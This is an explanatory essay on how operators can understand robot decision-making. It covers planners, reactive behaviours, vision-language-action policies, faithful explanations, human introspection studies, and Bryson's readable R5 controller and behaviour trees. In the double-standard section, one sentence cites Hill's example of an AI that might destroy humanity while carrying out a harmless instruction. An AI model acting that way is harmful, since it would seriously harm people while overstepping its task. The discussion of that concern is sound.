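# Making a robot's decision process understandable to its operator

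## How robots decide, and why operators lose track

A robot's controller turns sensor readings and goals into actions. Engineers either write it as a program or train it as a network. The operator, as distinct from an engineer or a bystander, directs or supervises the robot and can intervene. Operators often cannot tell why a robot did one thing and not another. Some researchers want to fix this by building controllers from parts a person can read, or by modelling them on the human mind. Others look inside trained networks or have robots explain their actions. A further group thinks proven reliability matters more than understanding. The most ambitious goal is for operators to understand a controller as well as they understand how they control their own actions. This goal appeals partly because of the hope that such understanding would protect operators against chance influences on the robot's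 decisions, such as a stray sensor reading.

Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics count cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most robots still perform narrow, repetitive sequences that someone programmed or steers remotely, as Parada noted in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), a Google DeepMind announcement. A welding arm that repeats one motion all day is easy for its operator to understand. Robots become harder to follow when they have to respond to surroundings nobody described to them in advance.

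### The loop from sensing to action

A small wheeled robot might search a damaged office building for people, using a camera, a microphone, a heat sensor and a distance sensor, while its operator sits outside watching the video on a tablet. Many times a second, the robot's controller reads the sensors, picks an action and sends commands to the motors, then reads the sensors again because the movement has changed what they register. Picking an action is called action selection, which Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, equate with the robot's decision making. In this sense, "decide" means only that the controller selected one of the available actions, not that it was aware or weighed reasons.

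Engineers design the decision step of the loop in three main ways. The oldest is planning from a model of the world. The search robot's controller combines its readings into a floor plan that marks walls, doors and searched rooms. A planner then compares possible routes and picks the best by some measure, such as the shortest route that covers every unsearched room. The robot takes the first step, updates the floor plan and plans again. If it drives past room 12 to reach room 14, an engineer can look up the reason in the controller, which holds the comparison of the two route lengths. Planning takes time, though, and errors in the model can lead to bad plans. If the distance sensor registers a toppled cabinet as a wall, the floor plan omits the room behind it and the planner never sends the robot there.

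In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks and colleagues proposed doing without the central model. Their robots ran several simple behaviours at once, each linking a few sensor readings directly to a response, and signals allowed one behaviour to override another. A reactive search robot might have four behaviours, in order of priority: back away from obstacles, return to the entrance when the battery runs low, approach anything warm, and otherwise wander. It responds quickly and each rule is simple, but the controller contains no route. The robot's path through the building depends on which behaviour is in control at each moment. Many robots combine the two methods, using a planner to choose the next room and behaviours to handle the driving.

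Nobody writes the rules of a learned policy. Engineers record a person driving the robot through many buildings, or let the robot practise in simulation and score the results. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs match the recordings or earn high scores. The finished policy might steer towards desks because people in the recordings often sheltered under them. Any such tendency would come from the combined arithmetic of millions or billions of numbers, with no line in the network that states it as a rule.

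### From written code to learned control

The learned policies that now attract the most attention are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers start with a model already trained on internet images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

Google's RT-1, an earlier learned controller, had 35 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes on 13 robots. Its successor, RT-2, followed in July 2023 with billions of parameters and was the first VLA. Google's engineers encoded robot movements as pieces of text, so a model built to produce sentences could also produce motions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a Coca-Cola can on a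 counter near photographs of three celebrities and typed "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot did so, although its robot training data had never included Swift. An operator could likewise tell the search robot to "check under the desks in the kitchen" without anyone having programmed it to recognize desks or kitchens.

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation at time t, oₜ, consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. Aₜ is the policy's output, usually a "chunk" of several future actions for an arm, though most navigation models still output one step at a time. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is a probability distribution over actions for a given observation. Several designs draw a sample from that distribution. In flow matching,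 the default in frontier systems according to Kadam and Parsa, the network starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. The same images and instruction can therefore produce different movements on different occasions. Other designs compute a single answer directly and avoid this source of variation.

VLAs also differ in how much of their process a person can read. Some are a single network from camera to motor. Others join a slow model that interprets the scene to a fast one that moves the robot, and the slow model passes the fast one a list of numbers with no plain meaning. A hierarchical design passes something a person can read, such as a short written subtask or a path drawn on the camera image. An operator could then read "look behind the counter" on the tablet, but the network that turns those words into wheel speeds would still be opaque.

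*Introducing Helix 02*, published by the humanoid robot maker Figure in January 2026, describes a network of 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code for balance and whole-body motion. The network learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement data and issues commands 1,000 times a second. A second network above it turns camera, touch and joint readings into target positions 200 times a second, and a slower model on top handles language and the order of tasks. Using this system, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen, completing 61 actions in four minutes without human help.

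According to Figure, older humanoids used separate controllers for walking and for handling objects. A state machine, which is a written set of modes with rules for switching between them, joined the controllers together: walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp. Figure calls those handoffs slow and brittle, and the dishwasher run supports the complaint. However, the old design helped operators because the robot was always in a named mode that a screen could show. Helix 02 moves better, but its top layer passes numbers to the layer below, so there are fewer places where a person could see what is going on.

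Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada introduced in July 2026, controls a humanoid robot from feet to fingertips, while a separate reasoning model plans the steps and tracks progress. *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that by November its successor was sorting car parts into trays on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Unfamiliar homes remain harder. According to Market Business News, Figure's newer Helix 2.5 completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes where it had never trained, against 9% for a version without the company's dataset of human behaviour. General-purpose models can also control robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with striking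 results by the fifth iteration.

A robot with a 96% success rate still fails in one of every 25 attempts, and someone on the factory floor has to work out what happened each time.

### Mental models, transparency and faithfulness

The operator predicts and corrects the robot using a mental model, a picture of how it works. A crude picture can be good enough, but some errors in it cause serious problems. Kadam and Parsa point out that most VLAs respond only to the current moment. An operator who has just watched the search robot go through the kitchen will naturally assume that its controller has some record of doing so. If the robot runs on such a VLA, it has no record and may search the kitchen again before it checks other rooms. The navigation model VLingNav does keep a memory, partly in words, to avoid exploring the same places again, but a robot running it could look identical from the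 outside to one with no memory.

According to Theodorou and colleagues, a person's trust in a robot is well calibrated when they have a mental model of it, rely on it within its abilities and know its limits. Too little trust leads people to refuse to use the robot, and too much leads them to keep using it after it has broken down.

Transparency is the degree to which a person can find out what a robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Other writers use the word more narrowly. The Principles of Robotics, which a British research council published in 2011, require only that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", so that nobody mistakes it for something else. Some researchers use the word to mean that the robot reports how reliable it is. Others mean that the robot alerts the user when it behaves unexpectedly, which helps only if its own software detects the fault. Theodorou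 and colleagues go further, arguing that a user should be able to request, at any time, an accurate account of the robot's abilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, along with any unexpected events. They accept that this account must leave out detail, because a controller can make decisions far faster than a person can tell one stimulus from the next.

Engineers of remote manipulators call a system "transparent" when the operator seems to touch the object directly and stops noticing the machine. A bomb-disposal technician, for example, moves a handle, and a distant arm copies the movement and sends back the forces it meets. In the sense that concerns understanding a controller, "transparent" means almost the opposite, that the operator can see the mechanism, as through the glass back of a watch.

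Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose the tablet shows "turning left: sound detected". There was a sound, and turning towards it would have been sensible, but the robot turned because its distance sensor detected an obstacle on the right. It would have turned without the sound. The message is plausible and correctly reports the sound, but it is unfaithful. It also does harm, because the operator may tell survivors to bang on the pipes in the mistaken belief that the robot will turn towards the noise.

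### Why watching is not enough

Without an explanation, the operator must infer the robot's decisions from its movements. If the search robot rolls up to a doorway, stops and turns back, several different events inside the controller could have produced those same movements.

| Why the robot turned back | What happens if the operator waits | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows a wall where a cabinet has fallen | The robot skips the room for the rest of the search | Correcting the map |
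| The battery fell below the level for returning | The robot drives to the entrance | A fresh battery, then a second trip |
| A behaviour that avoids drops responded to a shiny floor | The robot tries again and turns back again | Suspending that behaviour, once the operator has checked the floor |
| The learned policy had few doorways this dark in its training data | Hard to say; the next approach may succeed | Driving the robot through by remote control |

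An operator who guesses that the battery is the problem when the map is wrong will recharge the robot and send it back in, and the room will remain unsearched.

An engineer in a laboratory would separate these causes by running the robot again with one thing changed, but that seldom works in a real building. On the second approach, the robot arrives at a slightly different angle, the dust has shifted, the battery is lower, and a policy that samples its actions may pick a different one. If the robot then drives straight through, the operator has learned very little about the first attempt. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fault has an independent 5% chance of turning the robot back at each doorway, an operator who watches twenty doorways has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing it.

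A long run of success can also mislead an operator. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Their scores didn't show which features of the scene the policy depended on. Similarly, a search robot that finds every volunteer in a drill may be responding to human shapes or to their orange vests, and its operator can't tell which from the drill alone.

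Operators also lose track because robots decide so quickly. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and in that time the middle layer of Helix 02 issues about 50 new sets of joint targets. Nobody can follow decisions one by one at that rate, so any useful view of the controller has to summarise them.

Operators can also lose track of highly autonomous robots. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) describes a two-year observational study of people working with a remote robot. The obstacles to an accurate, shared understanding of the robot's surroundings, plans and actions changed with its level of autonomy, and high autonomy brought its own difficulties for users trying to keep their mental model up to date. This was an observational study of one system, so it cannot establish how large the effect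 is. It does suggest that a display designed for close remote control may give operators the wrong information once the same robot runs by itself.

### Predict, explain, correct

Operators can wrongly believe they understand a robot, so a useful measure of understanding has to test whether they can predict, explain and correct its behaviour. Predicting means saying beforehand what the robot will do in a given situation, such as whether it will enter a dark stairwell. Explaining means identifying the actual cause of an action afterwards. Correcting means choosing an intervention that changes the behaviour in the way the operator intended.

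An operator can have one of these abilities but lack another. After a month with the search robot, an operator may predict that it will stop at shiny floors without knowing that its sensor misreads them as a drop. That operator won't expect the robot to stop at a dark carpet, which the sensor misreads in the same way. Another operator may know exactly why the robot turned back but have no control on the tablet that would change its behavior. Pressing the stop button requires no understanding, so correction needs a stricter test. In the doorway case, the test is whether the room gets searched.

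Prediction is the easiest of the three to score, because a researcher can compare the operator's answer with the robot's next move. Explanation is the hardest, because the researcher must know the true cause of the robot's behaviour to score the answer. A planner or a set of written behaviours can record that cause in a log. With a learned policy, even the engineers who trained it may not know the cause.

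## How well people understand their own control, and what that standard asks of a robot

The self-knowledge standard requires an operator to understand a robot's controller as well as they understand their own control of their actions. This could mean at least three different things, though the standard sounds clear and demanding because most people feel that they know why they do things. Psychologists have found that people know some parts of their own decisions much better than others.

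### Three readings of the standard

The standard could mean that the controller should work as a person does, with something like human memory, attention and goals, so that operators can understand it by comparison with themselves. It could also mean that operators should be able to predict, explain and correct the robot's behavior as well as they can their own. A third reading is that the robot should give reasons for its actions, as a person can.

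A search robot can meet any one of these demands and fail the others. A planner compares every possible route before each move, which no person does when searching a building. But an operator who can see the planner's floor plan can still predict which room the robot will enter next, and can delete a wall that the plan shows by mistake.

Suppose the robot's controller is modelled on the human mind, so it recalls similar places and repeats what worked there. The robot once fell down a stairwell while working with another crew, and it has avoided stairwells ever since. A person might do the same for the same reason. The current operator never heard about the fall, so they are as puzzled as they would be by a new colleague who refused to take the stairs.

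Giving reasons guarantees even less, because a message such as "turning left: sound detected" can be unfaithful.

The standard also depends on which part of a person's control the robot's is compared with. People pick up a cup without knowing which muscles they tensed, so the standard can't require an operator to follow the thousand motor commands that Helix 02 issues each second. People find their own perception just as hard to observe. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that it would be absurd to ask people how far they relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth. The comparison matters mainly for choices, such as which room to enter or when to turn back, because people believe they know their reasons for those.

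### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson argued that this belief is often mistaken. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

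According to Nisbett and Wilson, people may explain a choice by reporting what would plausibly cause it, without consulting any memory of what did. Good workmanship is a more plausible reason to prefer a stocking than its position on the right, which is not a plausible reason at all. On this account, people correctly report a cause when it is both noticeable and plausible, and tend to miss it otherwise.

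Another of their experiments supports this account more directly. In it, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the mess in the baby's crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it increased the emotional impact. Students whose copies lacked the passage were shown it afterwards and predicted much the same effect. The readers' reports of how the passage had affected them were therefore no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

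Even a correct report may be partly luck. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to swing one cord as a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When he pressed them, slightly less than a third mentioned this hint. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead.

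The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) takes the idea further. It sets out the philosopher Peter Carruthers's theory that people know their own thoughts by interpretation, much as they know other people's, but have extra material to interpret, such as inner speech and mental images. If Carruthers is right, operators interpret a robot from its movements and display much as they interpret themselves, but with less evidence.

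The stocking experiment has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have settled a close choice even though something else mattered more to the shopper. And because the result shows only that position influenced the shoppers as a group, we can't tell from it whether any particular shopper gave a false reason.

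Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Each person judged 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

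Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said later that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Even with unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces, immediate detection did not rise above 27%. Most participants explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the substituted face had. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, rated those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

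The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) asked people to choose a favourite jam or tea, then secretly switched the samples. Tasters detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

Choice blindness shows that people can give convincing reasons for choices they didn't make, but not that their reasons for their real choices are false. After some swaps, participants described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports three experiments in which participants reported the mismatch more often when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Some of the people who said nothing may therefore have assumed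 that a competent experimenter had handed back the right card.

### When people do know

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what the person was attending to and when they speak. Someone who multiplies 24 by 17 while thinking aloud can report the steps accurately because they attend to each intermediate result. Someone asked afterwards why they liked a particular soap may have no such steps to recall, so they guess. An operator who talks while driving the search robot by hand can reliably say which door they are heading for, but may not know why it looked more promising than the next one.

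In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested whether careful questioning could improve people's reports. They repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After two of each student's three swapped choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The experimenter asked how the choice had unfolded, such as what the student looked at first and what happened just before they pointed, but never why they had chosen the face. Students detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview and 33% without one.

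This is a large difference, but the interview may not fully explain it. Students who answered the usual question were looking at the wrong face as they spoke, whereas the interviewed students described the original face before they saw the substitute. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Detecting a swap requires a good memory of the chosen face, which a person could have without knowing what made it attractive. In any case, such an interview would be too slow for an operator whose robot has just stopped in a doorway.

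*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, challenges the usual interpretation of the stocking experiment. It argues that the experiment tested whether people know the causes of their decision process, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. A shopper could accurately observe themselves comparing the stockings without knowing that the stockings' position had influenced the comparison. This may well be a successful defense of introspection, but it doesn't help the operator much, because when a robot turns back, the operator needs to know what caused it.

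The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used, such as deciding on a single attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting models to the choices and compared them with the reports.

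The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. Participants did less well at naming their whole method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% got it right, compared with about 17% by chance.

Morris and colleagues also checked whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices. They showed each decider's choices to another person and paid that person for accurate guesses about how the decider had chosen. The deciders still did better, so they had information the observers lacked. That information could come from direct introspection or from the inner speech and imagery that Carruthers describes.

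These findings can be reconciled with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes openly and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, whereas nobody told the shoppers to watch for the effect of position. People seem to know fairly well how they weigh the considerations in front of them, but much less well whether something they never considered has affected the result. Individual accuracy in the 2025 studies ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

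The self-knowledge standard may therefore not protect operators against chance influences on the robot's choices. An operator who understood the search robot only as well as they understand themselves might know that it tends to choose nearby rooms over distant ones, but never discover that it also tends to pick the door on the right.

### The double-standard dispute

If people understand themselves this unevenly, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* about software that helps decide matters such as loans and parole. They point out that draft professional guidelines call for explanations that reveal the internal processes behind a machine's decision, which human decision-makers don't provide for their own decisions. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within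 seconds and later give a respectable reason for approving the loan, perhaps without realising that the clothes mattered.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people accept human reasons anyway because those reasons help to justify an action in terms of beliefs and goals. They recommend explaining machines in a similar way, using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. They support a right to an explanation, but think that a short reason will often be more useful than a detailed account of a machine's internal workings. For the search robot's operator, an explanation such as "it turned back because it registered the shiny floor as a drop" would be far more useful than a printout of the network's numbers.

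Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

There are still good reasons to ask more of machines. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines and people are equally opaque, but argues that their opacity differs in kind. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, whereas those behind machine decisions change quickly and differ with the training data, the programming and the goal. The argument doesn't depend on extreme cases, although Hill's main example is the fear that an AI might destroy humanity while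 carrying out a harmless instruction, which no human decision-maker would do.

If a human searcher turns back at a doorway, the operator can guess at a smell of gas, a creaking floor or exhaustion, because any of these would make the operator turn back too. The guess may be wrong, but it comes from a short list of likely causes. A learned policy might turn back because the door frame resembles one in its training recordings, seen just before the driver reversed. Few operators would think of that, and what they learned about this robot might not apply to one with different training, or to the same robot after an update. People can manage with poor explanations from one another because they share so much background. An operator and a robot don't, so the robot's explanations have to supply more.

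People can also hold one another responsible for the reasons they give. A searcher who says "I skip rooms that smell of gas" has made a kind of commitment, and colleagues will ask what changed if the searcher walks into such a room the next day. Even an invented reason can affect what a person does next. In follow-up experiments on choice blindness, people who had explained a choice they never made tended to choose the substituted face when they saw the pair again. In a similar experiment on political opinions, shifts in attitude could last at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons.

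A message on a tablet has no such influence if separate software writes it after the controller has acted. The robot may display "avoiding wet floors" and then drive across the next wet floor without any conflict inside the controller. Engineers can build a robot whose written plan steers its actions, but then they need to show that it does. There is also no point in blaming the robot for inconsistency. The people who built, deployed and operate it are responsible, and they can't fix a faulty sensor or a gap in the training data if all they have is a plausible reason.

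Machines are also easier to examine than people, because an engineer can rerun a controller on recorded inputs but can't replay a loan officer's decision in the same way. Zerilli and colleagues make a good case for short, practical explanations and against giving people too much technical detail. Their comparison with humans is a much weaker reason to trust an explanation that nobody has checked.

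### What a defensible version requires

A defensible standard would be that operators can predict and correct the robot about as well as they can predict and correct themselves. The controller would not have to work like a human mind, although that might turn out to be one way of making it predictable. The robot's explanations would have to be better than those people give of their own actions, which are too unreliable to be a useful target. Any reason the robot gives should have to pass a check against the mechanism that produced the action.

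To measure parity in prediction, a researcher could first test how well the operator predicts their own driving. Suppose an operator looks at photographs of 40 doorways and writes down which ones they would drive the robot through by remote control. A week later, they drive the course and match their predictions at 34 doorways, or 85%. They then predict what the robot will do by itself at 40 comparable doorways. Parity would mean getting about 34 right. The researcher should choose the doorways so that the robot enters about half of them, because if it entered 90%, an operator could score 90% by always answering "enter".

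Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, argue that understanding comes in degrees and that no single test can establish it, since someone can pass a test and then fail when the situation changes slightly. They recommend asking a series of varied questions and using the failures to find where understanding breaks down. A question about shiny floors should therefore be followed by one about dark carpets.

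To test correction, the researcher could set up faults that make the robot skip rooms and count how often the operator gets those rooms searched. They could compare this with how often the same operator notices and fixes their own omissions when driving by hand. Where a mistake could kill someone, matching how well operators predict and correct themselves may not be enough. If an operator mispredicts their own choices at six doorways in 40, the same error rate would be worrying when predicting the choices of a heavy robot working near injured people.

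An engineer can check the robot's stated reasons using the same logic as the stocking experiment, by varying the possible cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the tablet says the robot turned left because of a sound, the engineer can replay the recorded sensor data to a copy of the controller with the sound removed. A policy that samples its actions needs many replays. If the copy turns left in 90 of 100 replays with the sound and 88 of 100 without it, the sound made little or no difference and the message was unfaithful. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different groups of people to find such influences, but an engineer with a good recording can put the same controller through the same moment again.

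## Controllers built from parts an operator can read

Engineers would have less need to test a robot's stated reasons if the operator's screen showed the actual rules that select its actions. Joanna Bryson, Robert Wortham and Andreas Theodorou built a robot that works this way at the University of Bath. Its controller is made of named parts with written conditions, which a person can read before the robot starts and watch while it runs.

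### Why the decision process should be readable

Bryson helped write the UK's Principles of Robotics. The fourth principle requires a robot's machine nature to be transparent and says that nobody should design robots to deceive and exploit vulnerable users. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, had robot companions partly in mind. A manufacturer could tell the owner of a robot pet that the pet had needs, then charge for meeting them. Boden and colleagues wanted owners to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot is and what it is for. They found this principle the hardest to word and left open how manufacturers should comply, mentioning bar codes and a public register as possibilities.

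An operator could learn from a register entry what a search robot was made to do, but not why it has just turned back. Theodorou and colleagues therefore take the principle to require access to the robot's ordinary decision-making as it happens. They argue mainly that because people write AI systems, these systems never need to be as mysterious as products of evolution such as the brain. An engineer can choose to build a controller from labelled parts. If so, an unreadable controller results from a design decision for which somebody is responsible.

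Without a readable controller, people may misunderstand what a robot is doing. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) write in *Improving Robot Transparency* that people evolved to understand other people and animals, not machines. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) recount a study of robots in an American hospital, where nurses kept asking whether a robot was supposed to be doing what it did or whether they had made a mistake. The nurses sometimes mistook correct behaviour for an error. A search robot's operator who did the same might call the robot back from a room that it was searching properly.

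Spoken explanations could help, but Wortham and colleagues point out that conversation takes time and generating language takes computing power. An operator can glance at a diagram while the robot keeps moving. Wortham and colleagues also cite evidence that when a robot is more transparent, people give it less of the credit and blame for a joint task and give the humans more. This fits Bryson's view that responsibility always lies with people.

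Some roboticists object to transparency because they think a companion robot has to deceive people a little to comfort them. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, replies that people become attached to fictional characters without being deceived, and that experiments could settle the matter. Wortham and Theodorou concede that a companion robot might be a worse companion if its workings are visible. The objection matters little for a search robot, because its operator wants to find survivors and doesn't need company.

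More seriously, the argument from authorship is weaker for learned policies, which have no written rules and so no ready-made parts to label. Bryson and colleagues can still say that someone chose to use a learned policy, but then they have to show that a readable controller could have done the job.

In *Robots That Make Sense*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) say the goal should be enough information to hold humans accountable. They reject complete comprehension as a goal because it would severely limit what people can achieve. If a robot is simple enough, however, its operator can know far more about its choices than people know about their own.

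### R5 and its six drives

R5 is a small tracked robot with a cheap Arduino microcontroller. It roams in search of people, as a robot might after a building collapse. It has infrared sensors at its corners, an ultrasonic distance sensor and a heat sensor on a moving head, and sensors that measure the distance travelled and the current in its motors.

Its controller runs a reactive plan, a fixed set of priorities and conditions that the controller rechecks several times a second. The top level of the plan has six drives. Each drive has a priority, a set of actions and a releaser, which is the condition that makes the drive eligible to run.

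| Drive, highest priority first | Releaser | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep (starts low and rises) | R5 is close to an obstacle and is not confirming a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save battery |
| Protect Motors | The motor current reaches a threshold, for example because R5 is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
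| Detect Human | The heat sensor registers a possible person, an obstacle is within a set distance ahead, and R5 has travelled far enough since it last confirmed a person | Moves and shows coloured lights to get the person to walk around in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | A corner sensor detects a nearby obstacle | Reverses slightly and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, slowing and turning for obstacles |

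Most of these conditions have obvious purposes. For instance, R5 sleeps only near an obstacle so that nobody trips over it in the middle of the floor.

On each cycle, the controller activates the highest-priority drive whose conditions hold. *Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019) describes planning software that does this, generally at eight cycles a second in the paper's experiments. A long action such as a turn returns the status "in progress", so the controller can check the other drives in the meantime. If a higher-priority drive interrupts a lower one, the controller waits until the lower drive's turn comes again, checks that its conditions still hold, and continues from the step it had reached.

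The table below shows some cycles from an imaginary run. Priorities range from 1 for Roam to 5 for Protect Motors, except that Sleep's priority starts at 0 and rises by 1 a minute. Between the later rows, R5 crosses open floor, where it can't sleep.

| Time | Situation | Eligible drives | Active drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Standing on open floor | Roam 1 | Roam |
| One cycle later | Moving, head still | Moving So Look 4, Roam 1 | Moving So Look |
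| Two cycles later | Moving, head scanning | Roam 1 | Roam |
| 30 seconds | Box by the left corner | Emergency Avoid 2, Roam 1, Sleep 0.5 | Emergency Avoid |
| 2 min 30 s | Heat and an obstacle ahead | Detect Human 3, Sleep 2.5, Roam 1 | Detect Human |
| 5 min 30 s | Box by the left corner | Sleep 5.5, Emergency Avoid 2, Roam 1 | Sleep |

R5 meets a box by its left corner twice. It backs away the first time and shuts down the second time. Someone who could see only the robot might conclude that the second box had broken it. An operator who knew the rule and could see Sleep's priority would have predicted the shutdown.

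A careful reader can also find problems in the plan before they happen. Suppose R5 jams against some rubble after a long run without sleep. The rubble is an obstacle, so Sleep is eligible, and Sleep at full strength outranks Protect Motors. R5 would then shut down without signalling for help. The motors would be safe, but the operator might not learn for several minutes that the robot was stuck.

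Changes to the plan are just as easy to see. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) first described R5 with a nearby obstacle as the only condition for Sleep. Detect Human also requires a nearby obstacle, so the robot could in principle have entered Sleep while confirming that it had found someone. The 2017 description rules this out with one extra condition. An engineer who retrained a learned policy to fix the same problem could not tell what else had changed by reading the policy.

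### Watching the plan run

Each drive has smaller parts below it. A competence is a set of steps with their own priorities and conditions, and it can retry a failed step a set number of times. An action pattern is a short fixed sequence, and the controller stops checking the conditions at the level just above until the sequence finishes or fails. Single actions, such as turning by a given angle, are at the bottom.

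As each of these parts runs, Instinct reports whether it has started, is still in progress, has succeeded, has failed or has met an error. It also reports sensor readings. R5 sends the reports over Wi-Fi to a server, which replaces code numbers with readable names and saves a log. The planner can still run 20 cycles a second when every part sends every kind of report.

The planner produces thousands of reports a minute, too many to read, so Theodorou developed a display called ABOD3. It draws the plan as a tree with the drives at the top. An element lights up when the planner calls it, glows more brightly the more often it has been called recently, and gradually dims. The operator can therefore see what the robot was doing a few seconds ago as well as what it is doing now. If two drives keep interrupting each other, both stay lit. The operator can hide the lower levels of the tree. A phone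 version shows the top levels beside the robot in the camera image, and the operator can tap to see more detail.

The planner that selects the actions also generates the reports, so ABOD3 avoids the main cause of unfaithful messages. Emergency Avoid lights up only when the controller has activated it. A message such as "turning left: sound detected" could appear only if the plan contained a drive with that condition and the controller had run it.

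The log helped Wortham and colleagues find a fault that they could not find just by watching the robot. R5 sometimes drove into obstacles it should have avoided, and they could not easily reproduce the collisions. When they watched the robot and the live trace together during a collision, they quickly found that an interaction between two drives caused the problem. Instinct also accepts changes to the plan while the robot is running, so whoever finds such a fault can correct it without reprogramming the robot.

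These were the robot's designers, who already knew what each drive was for. In the experiments reported in Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, strangers who saw the display understood R5 better than those who didn't, but their accuracy never exceeded 59%.

### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees are a more widely used kind of readable controller. They began in computer games, where designers needed characters that reacted quickly and were easy to edit. The controller sends a signal called a tick from the top of the tree several times a second, and a node runs only when a tick reaches it. Each node then returns success, failure or running.

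The main organising nodes are sequences and fallbacks. A sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first that fails or is still running, so it succeeds only if they all succeed. A fallback also ticks its children from left to right, but it stops at the first that succeeds or is still running, so it fails only if they all fail. The nodes at the ends of the branches are conditions, which check something, and actions, which do something.

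R5's task could be written as a fallback with these six children, in order:

1. Sequence: awake for five minutes? → near an obstacle? → not confirming a person? → sleep
2. Sequence: motors overloaded? → stop and signal for help
3. Sequence: moving with the head still? → start scanning
4. Sequence: possible person nearby? → confirm the person
5. Sequence: obstacle at a corner? → reverse and turn
6. Roam

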